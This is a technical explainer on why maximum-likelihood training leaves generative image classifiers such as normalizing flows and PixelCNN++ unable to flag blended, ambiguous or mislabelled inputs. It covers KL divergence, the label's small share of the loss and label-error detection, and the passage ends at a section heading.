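# Why maximum-likelihood training can leave generative classifiers unable to detect ambiguous and mislabelled inputs

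## What a generative classifier is and how it can flag a bad input

A generative classifier learns the distribution of inputs within each class and labels a new input with the class that makes it most probable. A discriminative classifier, the usual kind in image recognition, learns only to map inputs to labels. Unlike a discriminative classifier, a generative one also provides a probability density for the input itself. In principle, a low density can expose an image that belongs to no class, and the density of an image together with its label can expose a label that does not fit. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested whether image models can detect such inputs and labels when trained by maximum likelihood, the standard method.

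### Telling stars from galaxies

Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, explains the two approaches with a sky survey that has to sort objects into stars and galaxies. Write x for the measurements of an object and y for its class. A discriminative model takes x and outputs the posterior p(y|x), the probability of each class given the measurements. A generative model learns p(x|y), the density of the measurements among stars and, separately, among galaxies. It also needs the prior p(y), which is how common each class is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

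p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes.

If the classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y). It has to compute p(x|y) once for every class, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out.

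Suppose the only measurement is the object's apparent width, x, in arbitrary units. Let x follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both classes, centred on 0 for stars and on 4 for galaxies, with equal priors. The logarithm of the galaxy density over the star density is then 4x − 8. An object at x = 0 is a star at odds of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, and an object at x = 2 is equally likely to be either.

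Logistic regression, the textbook discriminative classifier, assumes the same straight line in x. Ting derives this result for any number of measurements, provided that both classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix. The two approaches can therefore have the same posterior. At x = 12, far beyond any ordinary galaxy, both models give log-odds of 40 in favour of a galaxy, which is nearly certain. But only the generative model also gives the object a density, roughly 10⁻¹⁵, which strongly suggests that it is neither a star nor a galaxy. Ting compares this to language. A person who has only learned to tell German from Portuguese may confidently classify Finnish as one of them, while a speaker of both would recognise that it is neither.

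The extra work reduces accuracy. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) recounts the classic comparison by Ng and Jordan, who found that generative classifiers approach their final error rate with fewer examples but that discriminative classifiers end up with lower error. The generative classifier in that comparison is usually naive Bayes, which treats measurements as independent within a class. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so generative classification of photographs required neural networks that could model whole images.

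### Likelihood, bits per dimension and KL divergence

The likelihood of an example is the density the model gives it, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that density. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that minimize the average NLL over the training data.

For images, researchers usually report the NLL in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of values in the image. Lower is better. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets this figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value, which takes 8 bits uncompressed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a scheme based on a model that reaches 3 bits per dimension would compress it from about 24,600 bits to about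 9,200.

Pixel values are whole numbers, but most of these models are continuous densities, so a model could get an arbitrarily high score by placing narrow spikes of density on the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value before training. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the average log-density on the noisy data cannot exceed the log-likelihood of a matching discrete model on the original pixels, so the score can still be interpreted in terms of compression.

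KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over examples x that come from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes the answer. Put the data first and the model second, and it splits into two averages over the data:

KL(data‖model) = average of log p_data(x) − average of log p_model(x).

Training cannot change the data, so the first average is a constant. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is the expected NLL. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) shows, for the kind of model described below, that maximum likelihood minimises a sample estimate of KL(data‖model), up to that constant. The same holds for labelled data, with the pair (x, y) in place of x. Section 2 of the paper by Fetaya and colleagues incorrectly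 states that maximum likelihood minimises KL(model‖data), but Section 3 gives the correct direction. An appendix then proposes KL(data‖model) as a better objective, although maximum likelihood already minimises it.

The direction of the KL divergence matters whenever the model cannot match the data exactly. For example, data might fall on the left of three positions half the time, on the right half the time and never in the middle. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all three has a KL(data‖model) of 0.58 bits, even though a third of its probability sits where no data occur. Its KL(model‖data) is infinite. A model that always predicts left has an infinite KL(data‖model), because it rules out half of the data, but a KL(model‖data) of 1 bit. Maximum likelihood therefore penalises a model far more for leaving out real data than for assigning probability where no data occur. Theis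 and colleagues saw this when they fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. The maximum-likelihood fit gave no data point an extremely small probability and put a lot of mass on regions without data. Switching to KL(model‖data) is difficult because it requires the true density of the data, which nobody can write down for photographs.

### Normalizing flows with one Gaussian per class

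Most of the experiments on this question use normalizing flows, because a flow gives an exact density for every image. A flow is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) with the same number of entries. The vector z, the image's position in latent space, has a simple known distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

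log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f expands a tiny volume around x. In one dimension, if f doubles lengths near x, the probability in a short interval around x is spread over an interval twice as long around z, so the density at x is twice the density at z. For real images, the network is a long stack of simple layers. A typical layer leaves half of the entries unchanged, then scales and shifts the rest by amounts computed from the unchanged half. Such a layer is easy to invert, and it contributes the sum of the logarithms of its scale factors to the formula.

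To make a classifier, one gives each class its own Gaussian in latent space, with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y:

log p(x|y) = log N(z; μ_y, Σ_y) + log |det J(x)|.

The determinant term is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, give every class a Gaussian with identity covariance. If the priors are also equal, the log-odds between two classes are half the difference of the squared distances from z to their means, so the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. The paper illustrates the intended behaviour with a point close to one mean (confident), a point near the boundary between two classes (uncertain) and a point far from both means (out of distribution).

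The picture is a helpful but incomplete guide to density. The determinant doesn't affect which class the classifier picks, but it can raise or lower an image's density wherever z falls. An image whose z lies between two classes can still have a high density if the determinant there is large enough.

Fetaya and colleagues used a version of Glow, an image flow that Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in 2018, with one Gaussian for each of the ten classes. Other generative models can be used with Bayes' rule in the same way, although a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, only approximates log p(x|y).

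### Posterior, input density and joint likelihood

A trained generative classifier offers three quantities to check: the posterior p(y|x), the input density p(x) and the joint likelihood p(x,y) of an input with a label. They are connected by

log p(x,y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x).

Any input density can go with any posterior. A model may therefore classify perfectly and still have a useless p(x), or the reverse.

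Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built three detectors for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to force a wrong answer. The density detector rejects an input if −log p(x) is too many standard deviations above its average on the training data. The joint detector does the same with −log p(x,y), using the predicted label as y. The posterior detector rejects an input if its class probabilities, p(y|x), differ too much from the average probabilities for training examples of the predicted class.

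The stars and galaxies from earlier show how the quantities come apart.

| Object and its given label | Posterior for "galaxy" | Input density | Joint likelihood with the given label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 0, labelled star | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Width 0, labelled galaxy | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.00007 |
| Width 2, labelled star | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Width 12, labelled galaxy | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

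A wrong label on an ordinary input can show up in the joint likelihood but not in the input density, because nothing is wrong with the input itself. In the table, the false label cuts the joint likelihood by a factor of about 3,000, and only about one real galaxy in 16,000 lies as far from the galaxy average as this star does. The check has to use the label given with the example. The detector of Li and colleagues uses the predicted label instead, which suits a search for attacks but would miss a labelling error in a dataset. Another option is to check the posterior of the given label, here 0.0003, which leaves out the variation in p(x) between inputs. That variation is harmless with a single measurement, but with thousands of pixels the label accounts for only a small part of the joint likelihood.

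"Ambiguous" has two meanings in this literature, and they call for different checks. Fetaya and colleagues use it for a pixel-by-pixel blend of two real images from different classes, αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the result looks like a double exposure rather than a photograph of a single object. They class such blends as outliers and expect a decent model, at a minimum, to assign low likelihood to those near the middle. The relevant check is therefore whether p(x) is low, though ideally the posterior would also favour neither class.

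A naturally ambiguous image is a real picture that people would label differently, such as a blurred animal that some call a cat and others a dog. It may be an ordinary member of the data, in which case a good model should give it a typical density, and only a posterior split between the classes should flag it. Li and colleagues assign such inputs to the posterior detector. In their synthetic example, the two classes form rings that cross. Points at the crossings lie on both rings, well inside the data, and the detectors that reject them use the class probabilities.

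The toy survey can produce either case. With the class averages at 0 and 4, an object at the midpoint is ambiguous but not unusual, since nearly one star in twenty lies at least that far from the star average. If the galaxy average moves to 10, an object at the new midpoint of 5 is just as ambiguous, but its density drops to about 1.5 millionths. A low density for a blend therefore depends on a gap between the classes and on a model that assigns little probability to that gap.

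### Why a model of the whole input should be harder to fool

A discriminative network can ignore anything in the image that does not help it choose a label. Ardizzone and colleagues argue that such networks are most accurate near the boundaries between classes and less accurate farther away, where training does not penalise errors. A generative classifier must model the whole image, because every pixel counts towards the likelihood. A flow also cannot discard information, because it must be able to rebuild x from z.

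In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) apply this idea to shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the label in the training data. In a collection of celebrity portraits with very few blond men, a discriminative classifier can predict hair colour fairly well from gender, but a generative classifier also has to model the hair.

The hope that generative classifiers can detect adversarial examples rests on the conjecture that attacks work by pushing an input away from the region where real data lie. If so, a model of that region should give the altered input a low density. Fetaya and colleagues add a reason why class labels might help. They knew that generative models trained without labels often give higher likelihoods to images from a different dataset than to their own training data. But a classifier has to separate its classes,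 so they reasoned that the likelihood under each class must fall towards the boundary, and that an accurate model might therefore reject inputs from the wrong class. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because accuracy requires the ratio between the class likelihoods to change across the boundary, and that ratio can change while both likelihoods stay high.

Fetaya and colleagues tested whether generative classifiers can flag bad inputs, both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They gave their models adversarial examples, ordinary test images paired with a wrong label, and blends of two images.

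## Why the likelihood objective gives the class label little weight

A generative classifier can expose a wrong label only if it gives the image a clearly higher density under the correct label. Fetaya and colleagues trained a flow by maximum likelihood, but it often gave images the highest density under a wrong class, so it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ardizzone and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminative network on the same dataset, and it reached 93.5%. Fetaya and colleagues attributed their flow's low accuracy to the loss itself, because the label accounts for very little of it.

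### The label's share of the loss

The joint likelihood is the product of p(x) and p(y|x), so the average NLL over labelled data is a sum:

average of −log p(x,y) = average of −log p(x) + average of −log p(y|x).

The input term, −log p(x), depends only on how well the model predicts the images. A discriminative classifier minimises only the label term, −log p(y|x). Maximum likelihood adds the two terms with equal weight, so reducing the input term by one bit lowers the loss as much as reducing the label term by one bit.

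Suppose there are C equally common classes and a model gives each image the same density under all of them. By Bayes' rule, its posterior is 1/C for every class, so the label term is log C. A perfect classifier has a label term of zero. Ignoring the label therefore adds at most log C to the loss, and adds less if some images are ambiguous, because then even the true posterior leaves some doubt about the label.

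Researchers usually train on −log p(x|y) instead of the joint NLL. With fixed and equal priors, the two differ only by the constant log C, so the gradients are the same.

The same bound follows from data compression. If the receiver of an image already has its label, the sender may be able to use a shorter message, but the label saves at most log C bits on average. If it saved more, the sender could send the label first, using log C bits, then the image in its shorter form, and use fewer bits in total than the best possible code for the image alone.

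For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, log C is 3.32 bits. The flow's score of 3.47 bits per dimension, multiplied by 3,072 colour values, comes to about 10,660 bits for an image. The label accounts for at most 0.03% of that, or 0.001 bits per dimension. Researchers usually report these scores to two decimal places, so a model that uses the label perfectly and one that ignores it might have identical published scores.

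The label carries little weight even when there are many more classes. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the label is worth at most about 10 bits. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) puts this at 0.003 bits per pixel for a 32 × 32 image, which is correct only if each pixel's three colour values are counted separately. Supplying the label made no large difference to the likelihood in that work, even though it greatly improved the look of the generated images and the classes were clearly distinct.

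Fetaya and colleagues also cite earlier work in which class-conditional models scored slightly worse than models trained without labels. Although the label is extra information, it can improve the score so little that a small difference in how well training went could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Larger savings elsewhere in the image

The label's 0.03% share of the loss does not by itself explain poor classification. Training depends on how the loss changes with the model's parameters, so adding a constant to the loss has no effect. Much of the 10,660 bits may be such a constant, due to randomness in the images that no model could predict. If the flow had already matched the true density of the images, the loss could have fallen further only through better use of the label, and training could have achieved this however small the label's share. The 3.32 bits should therefore be compared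 with the reductions in loss that were still available elsewhere.

Those savings were large. Fetaya and colleagues also trained a version of PixelCNN++, a different kind of image model, which reached 3.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The flow was 0.42 bits per dimension worse, or about 1,290 bits per image, although the comparison is approximate because they added channels of random noise to the flow's input. An improvement of just 0.01 bits per dimension, perhaps from a better model of textures, saves 31 bits per image, nine times as much as the label can save. A network that can either model textures slightly better or separate the classes perfectly therefore lowers its loss more by modelling textures.

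PixelCNN++ makes it easy to see how thinly the label's contribution is spread. As *PixelCNN++* (2017) explains, the model breaks the density of an image into a product of predictions for single colour values, each based on the values before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁,x₂) …

The label can improve these 3,072 predictions by 3.32 bits in total, or about a thousandth of a bit each. To classify an image, the model adds up the small differences between classes over all the predictions. If each difference is off by 0.01 bits in favour of the same wrong class, the errors add up to 31 bits and outweigh the real evidence.

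Ignoring the label adds at most log C to the loss, but a confident mistake can add far more. A model that gives the correct class a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits for that image, six times as much as a uniform guess. Fetaya and colleagues reasonably suspected that this penalty might push the classes together, since a model that hardly distinguishes them cannot be confidently wrong. But they saw no significant difference when they replaced the Gaussian for each class with Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which penalise distant points less.

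### Attraction without repulsion

Ardizzone and colleagues describe the weak training signal in terms of forces in latent space. With their identity-covariance Gaussians, the class-conditional NLL of an example from class y is

½‖z − μ_y‖² − log |det J(x)| + constant.

Only the centre of the example's own class, μ_y, appears in this expression. Training draws z and μ_y together, but the positions of the other centres do not directly affect the loss for that example.

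Splitting the objective into an input term and a label term shows why it does not push z away from the wrong centres overall. The input term pulls z towards every class centre, in proportion to that class's posterior probability, because being near any centre raises p(x). The label term pulls z towards the centre of its labelled class and pushes it away from the others. For each wrong class, the pull from the input term exactly cancels the push from the label term.

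If two classes have centres at 0 and 4 in a single latent dimension, an example of the first class at z = 2 has a posterior probability of one half for each class. The input term pulls the example towards each centre with a strength of 1. The label term pulls it towards 0 and pushes it away from 4, each with a strength of 1. The two terms add up to a pull of 2 towards the correct centre and no force from the wrong one. A discriminative classifier has only the label term, so the example is still pushed away from the wrong centre.

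Ardizzone and colleagues argue that, without repulsion, the centres tend to collapse together and the flow ends up modelling the images without regard to class. The likelihood does favour separate classes, but only by log C for C classes, so their further claim that the flow receives no penalty when the classes overlap is not quite right. If ten perfectly separable classes share one Gaussian, each class gets only a tenth of the probability it would have in a Gaussian of its own. Every image then has a tenth of the density it could have, which lowers its log-likelihood by 3.32 bits. This penalty comes from the determinant, because a class with its own Gaussian can expand into more of latent space.

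Ardizzone and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 partly fit this account. A flow that learned its centres by class-conditional likelihood misclassified 61.75% of images and scored 4.81 bits per dimension. The same network trained without labels scored 4.80, so the labels made no visible difference to the fit. When the centres were instead fixed at separate points on a sphere, where they could not collapse, the error fell to 40.04%, at 4.83 bits per dimension. Collapsing centres therefore seem to explain a good part of the failure. But the flow still misclassified 40% of images with its centres held apart, so it must have another problem, probably the small reward for putting each image near the right centre.

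### The likelihood cost of higher accuracy

Fetaya and colleagues trained three versions of their flow. The base version used the likelihood alone. The reweighted version added a classification term with a much larger weight, and the split-prior version also reserved a small part of latent space for the class. They also trained PixelCNN++ with and without reweighting. PixelCNN++ normally predicts each colour value with a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, but they assigned each class its own distribution from the mixture.

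The last column of the table converts each loss of fit into bits per image, relative to the same model trained by likelihood alone. For MNIST, the conversion uses 1,024 values per image because the digits were padded to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Model and dataset | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Extra bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood alone | 56.8% | 3.47 | – |
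| Flow, CIFAR-10 | Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 | 215 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | Split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 | 184 |
| Flow, MNIST | Likelihood alone | 96.9% | 0.95 | – |
| Flow, MNIST | Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 154 |
| Flow, MNIST | Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 51 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood alone | 25.48% | 3.05 | – |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Reweighted | 85.78% | 3.34 | 891 |

Rounding makes the extra bits uncertain by up to about 31 bits for CIFAR-10 and 10 bits for MNIST, but every loss of fit is still many times larger than the 3.32 bits that the label can save. The smallest loss, 51 bits for the split prior on MNIST, is about 15 times as large, and the 891 bits for PixelCNN++ are nearly 270 times as large.

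The reduction in the label term was probably smaller still, since the base flow already classified more than half of the images correctly. If a classifier always gives its first choice a probability of 56.8%, spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, and is right 56.8% of the time, its label term is 2.4 bits. With 83.2% in place of 56.8%, the label term is 1.2 bits. By this rough estimate, reweighting reduced the flow's label term by about 1.2 bits and increased its image term by more than 200. Anyone who chose between the two flows by likelihood would choose the worse classifier, as they would in every comparison in the table between a model trained by likelihood alone and its more accurate counterpart.

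However, some of the loss of fit that comes with higher accuracy depends on how the class enters the model. The split prior gave both higher accuracy and better likelihood than reweighting on both datasets, most clearly on MNIST, where it lost a third as many bits.

A better fit did not bring better classification either. PixelCNN++, trained by likelihood alone, fitted CIFAR-10 much better than the flow did but was less than half as accurate. The comparison is weakened by the very different ways the two models use the class. PixelCNN++ could represent each class only through a single bell-shaped distribution per colour value, which may be a poor way to use the label. The result is still evidence against the assumption that improving the likelihood is enough to improve accuracy.

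### When maximum likelihood finds the best classifier

Maximum likelihood and accurate classification don't conflict in principle. If the model can represent the true joint distribution, the data are unlimited, and training finds the best parameters, then maximum likelihood recovers the true p(x,y). Bayes' rule then gives the true posterior, and no classifier can make fewer errors than one that always picks the most probable class under that posterior. The label's small share of the loss doesn't matter at this optimum, because the input term and the label term are both as low as they can be.

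The KL divergence shows how close to this ideal a model has to be. For labelled data, it splits in the same way as the NLL:

KL for the pairs (x,y) = KL for the inputs x + average KL for the labels given x.

Neither part can be negative, so if a model is within 1 bit of the true joint distribution, its label term is within 1 bit of the best possible value. But 1 bit per image is only 0.0003 bits per dimension. Judging by PixelCNN++, the flow missed the true distribution by more than a thousand bits. It could still have classified well, but its likelihood did not guarantee that.

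A generative classifier trained by maximum likelihood therefore classifies poorly only if the model cannot represent the true distribution, there is too little data, or training fails to find the best parameters. Older and simpler classifiers show how the first two causes work.

A clinic uses two independent tests to distinguish two equally common diseases. Test A is right 70% of the time and test B 90% of the time. The records mistakenly list the result of test A three times, and naive Bayes treats all four entries as independent evidence. Each copy of A contributes 0.85 to the log-odds, or 2.54 in total, while B contributes 2.20. Naive Bayes therefore follows A whenever the tests disagree, so its overall accuracy is only 70%, when following B would give 90%. More data would not help, because every probability that naive Bayes estimates is already correct and the error comes from assuming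 independence. Logistic regression can give the copies less weight and reach 90%.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, analysed this kind of difference by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression. They chose this pair because both can classify by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and they differ only in how they fit the weights. With unlimited data, logistic regression (in a version that minimises classification errors directly) reaches the lowest error any such rule can achieve. Naive Bayes also produces a rule of this form, so its error cannot be lower and may be higher.

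Ng and Jordan also show that, with n input features, naive Bayes can come close to its final error with a number of training examples proportional to log n, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. The result requires, roughly, that a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class and that few examples fall near the decision boundary. Experiments on 15 standard datasets largely followed the theory. Naive Bayes had lower error at first, and logistic regression matched or beat it as the training data grew. On a few datasets, most of them particularly small, logistic regression never caught up.

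We have little reason to expect an image flow to learn as quickly as naive Bayes, which needs so few examples because it estimates each input separately. Ng and Jordan point out that this advantage disappears if each Gaussian has a full covariance matrix, because estimating the matrix takes a number of examples proportional to n. A flow models even more complicated dependencies between pixels. Ng and Jordan also discuss Efron's earlier analysis of the case where the classes really are Gaussian. The generative model is then correct, and it uses the data more efficiently than logistic regression. Generative training is therefore at a disadvantage in Ng and Jordan's own analysis because its model of the inputs is wrong.

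More than two decades before the work on flows, Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) split the log-likelihood into an input term and a label term in *Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They studied Bayesian networks, which are graphs that specify which variables depend directly on which others. Their method chose the graph with the best score, which combined the likelihood with a penalty for each additional parameter. They warned that with many inputs the input term dominates, so a large error in the class probabilities may hardly affect the score.

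Friedman and colleagues tested this on 25 datasets, with naive Bayes for comparison. The learned networks were significantly better on six datasets and significantly worse on six. The datasets on which they did poorly all had more than 15 inputs. In two of the worst cases, with 35 and 36 inputs, the network used only five inputs to predict the class. Connecting the class to more inputs would have required more parameters, and the gain in likelihood was too small to justify them. Friedman and colleagues note that enough data would solve the problem, because the best-scoring network then approaches the true distribution.

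Their remedy also shows that likelihood training can produce good classifiers. They required every input to depend on the class and allowed each to depend on at most one other input. Within these limits, they still chose the connections by maximum likelihood. The resulting classifiers generally outperformed naive Bayes and were competitive with C4.5, a leading decision-tree method of the time. Forcing the network to use the class in its predictions was enough to make a likelihood-trained model useful. Grossman and Domingos, in *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood*, blamed the mismatch between likelihood and classification. They changed the objective instead, choosing the connections by how well the network predicted the class given the inputs.

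It is less clear which limit was responsible in the flows from 2020. Reweighting raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.2%, so the dataset and the invertible architecture both allowed much better classification. But the experiments did not establish whether the network could have combined that accuracy with a score of 3.47 bits per dimension. If it could, a solution with an even higher likelihood existed and training failed to find it. Otherwise, separating the classes used capacity that the network needed for the rest of the image. The better results with the split prior suggest that at least part of the reweighted flow's loss of fit was avoidable.

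## Why an incorrect label barely changes the likelihood of an image

Fetaya and colleagues found that even flows that classified well did not detect images with wrong labels as outliers. A wrong label changes an image's likelihood far less than the likelihood varies from one image to the next.

### Likelihood under the correct and the wrong class

Fetaya and colleagues computed the NLL of every test image under its correct class and under whichever wrong class gave it the highest density. The histograms of the two sets of scores largely overlap, even for a model that classifies well, so the wrong labels do not produce outliers. A threshold on the joint likelihood that rejects most of the incorrectly labelled images would therefore reject most of the correctly labelled ones too.

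A wrong label is hardest to detect when it names the most likely wrong class, because a label drawn at random from the nine wrong classes would usually fit the image worse. This case is also realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives the example of a tiger, which people are more likely to mislabel as a cheetah than as a CD player.

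For the 16.8% of CIFAR-10 test images that the reweighted flow misclassifies, the wrong label even raises the likelihood.

The evidence comes mainly from flow models. Fetaya and colleagues write that PixelCNN++ behaves similarly, but they report only its accuracy and fit.

### The gap that a confident prediction needs

A classifier can be almost certain of the correct class without giving it a much higher log-likelihood than the others. Suppose that C classes are equally common and that the log-likelihood of an image is higher under the correct class than under every other class by at least g. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the correct class is then at least

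1 / (1 + (C − 1)e^(−g)).

For this to equal 1 − δ, the gap has to be

g = log(C − 1) + log((1 − δ)/δ).

Fetaya and colleagues use log C instead of log(C − 1), which makes the gap slightly larger than necessary. For ten classes and δ = 0.00001 (99.999% confidence), their formula gives 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats (natural-logarithm units), or 19.9 bits. They report the gap as "about 6", which is correct only for base-10 logarithms. The discrepancy does not affect their argument, because they compare the gap with likelihoods in the thousands.

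The 19.9 bits come to 0.0065 bits per dimension when spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The gap also grows very slowly with confidence. A confidence of 99% requires about 10 bits, and lowering δ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ requires only about 336.

The formula gives the gap that is sufficient for a certain level of confidence, but a model could have much larger gaps. With large gaps, each mistake adds a large amount to the loss. If the reweighted flow separated the classes by 1,800 bits on every test image and still misclassified 16.8% of them, its label term would average about 300 bits, roughly 90 times its value for a uniform guess. Fetaya and colleagues similarly note that a wrong label would stand out only if the model were far more confident than its error rate justifies. Training penalizes such mistakes only on training images, so it cannot rule out excessive confidence on new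 ones. The overlapping histograms are more direct evidence that the gaps were small.

### How much the likelihood varies between images

Fetaya and colleagues did not publish the standard deviation of their likelihoods, but a detail of their adversarial experiments allows a rough estimate. To reject suspicious inputs, they set a threshold of 4.0 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and 78.6% of the real test images fell below it. The mean for the reweighted flow was 3.54. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 78.6% of them lie below a point 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is

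(4.0 − 3.54) / 0.79 ≈ 0.58 bits per dimension,

or about 1,800 bits per image. This is only an illustration, because the true distribution may be skewed, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred for the spread to be as small as the label gap.

Suppose that every wrong label adds exactly 19.9 bits to the NLL. At the threshold of 4.0, the detector would reject 21.7% of the mislabelled images and 21.4% of the correctly labelled ones. The probability that a random mislabelled image gets a more suspicious score than a random correctly labelled one (the AUROC) would be 0.503, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. For an AUROC of 0.9, a wrong label would have to add about 3,200 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 10⁹⁷³ to 1 against the wrong class.

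On MNIST, the threshold was 1.4 bits per dimension, and every test image fell below it. The reweighted flow averaged 1.10, so a wrong label would have to add about 300 bits to push an average digit over the threshold. That is 15 times the gap needed for 99.999% confidence. The flow classified 99% of digits correctly, so high accuracy alone does not make the joint likelihood useful for finding wrong labels.

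Most of the variation in likelihood between images seems to come from their complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for images from a dozen datasets. They also compressed each image with a lossless format such as PNG and used the compressed size as a measure of complexity. The correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. In a controlled version of the experiment, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole image was a single colour, and the log-likelihood rose at each step.

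The correlation is probably weaker within CIFAR-10 alone, since it was measured across datasets ranging from plain colours to pure noise. Still, it helps to explain why the label's effect on the joint likelihood is so hard to detect. A photograph of a frog among leaves takes many more bits to describe than one of an aeroplane against a clear sky, whatever their labels.

Serrà and colleagues propose subtracting the image's compressed size from the NLL, which makes the score much better at recognising images from other datasets. The same correction should reduce the spread that hides a wrong label, but it would have to be extremely precise, because the label gap of 19.9 bits is only about two and a half bytes of a compressed file.

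### Comparing labels on the same image

There is a much simpler way to remove the variation between images. For a single image x with two possible labels, a and b,

log p(x,a) − log p(x,b) = log p(a|x) − log p(b|x).

The input term, log p(x), is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels exactly.

Suppose a dataset contains an aeroplane against the sky, wrongly labelled "bird", and a correctly labelled frog among leaves. Under their correct labels, the aeroplane has an NLL of 9,100 bits and the frog 12,700, about one standard deviation below and above the mean respectively. The wrong label raises the aeroplane's NLL by only 20 bits, to 9,120, so a detector that flags high joint NLLs would still rank the frog as far more suspicious. The error is easy to detect from the posterior, where the odds of "bird" against "aeroplane" are only about one in a million.

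The negative result of Fetaya and colleagues therefore applies only to thresholds on the joint likelihood. An accurate generative classifier clearly contains information about wrong labels, but the useful information is in the posterior, which a discriminative classifier provides too. The discriminative network that Ardizzone and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was also about ten percentage points more accurate than the reweighted flow. For this task, modelling a density over whole images has so far offered no clear advantage.

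### False alarms when wrong labels are rare

The posterior can reveal a wrong label only if the classifier identifies the image correctly. The simplest rule is to flag every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. Suppose that 1% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, and that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes and are unrelated to the labelling errors.

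If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a classifier with 84% accuracy disagrees with about 98 of them. It misses the other two or so because it makes the same mistake as the labeller. It also disagrees with 16% of the 9,900 correct labels, which produces 1,584 false alarms. The precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, is therefore 98 out of 1,682, or about 6%.

| Classifier accuracy | Wrong labels flagged (of 100) | Correct labels flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
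|---|---|---|---|
| 56.8% | 95 | 4,277 | 2% |
| 84% | 98 | 1,584 | 6% |
| 93.5% | 99 | 644 | 13% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The first row shows the accuracy of the flow trained by likelihood alone, and the third row shows the accuracy of the discriminative network. All four classifiers find nearly every wrong label, but they differ greatly in how many correct labels a person would have to check. Even at 99% accuracy, half of the flags are false alarms, because the classifier makes mistakes as often as the labellers do.

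Flagging only the most confident disagreements can improve precision. Northcutt and colleagues did this for the test sets of ten well-known datasets. They obtained class probabilities from models that had not been trained on the labels being checked, then used a method called confident learning to estimate how many labels were wrong. They ranked the examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, and flagged as many of the lowest-ranked examples as there were estimated errors. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

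On the CIFAR-10 test set, the method flagged 275 of the 10,000 images, and the workers confirmed 54 errors. The precision was about 20%, even though the confirmed errors made up only 0.54% of the test set. The true error rate may be higher, since nobody checked the images that the method had not flagged. Across the ten datasets, the average precision was 51%.

In 32 of the 54 confirmed errors, no majority of workers agreed on any answer, and a majority preferred the class the method had suggested in only 18. Some wrongly labelled images in real data are therefore naturally ambiguous, and a split posterior may suit them better than a confident correction. This also undermines the table's assumption that labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, because an image that confuses people may well confuse the classifier too.

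### Which scores work best

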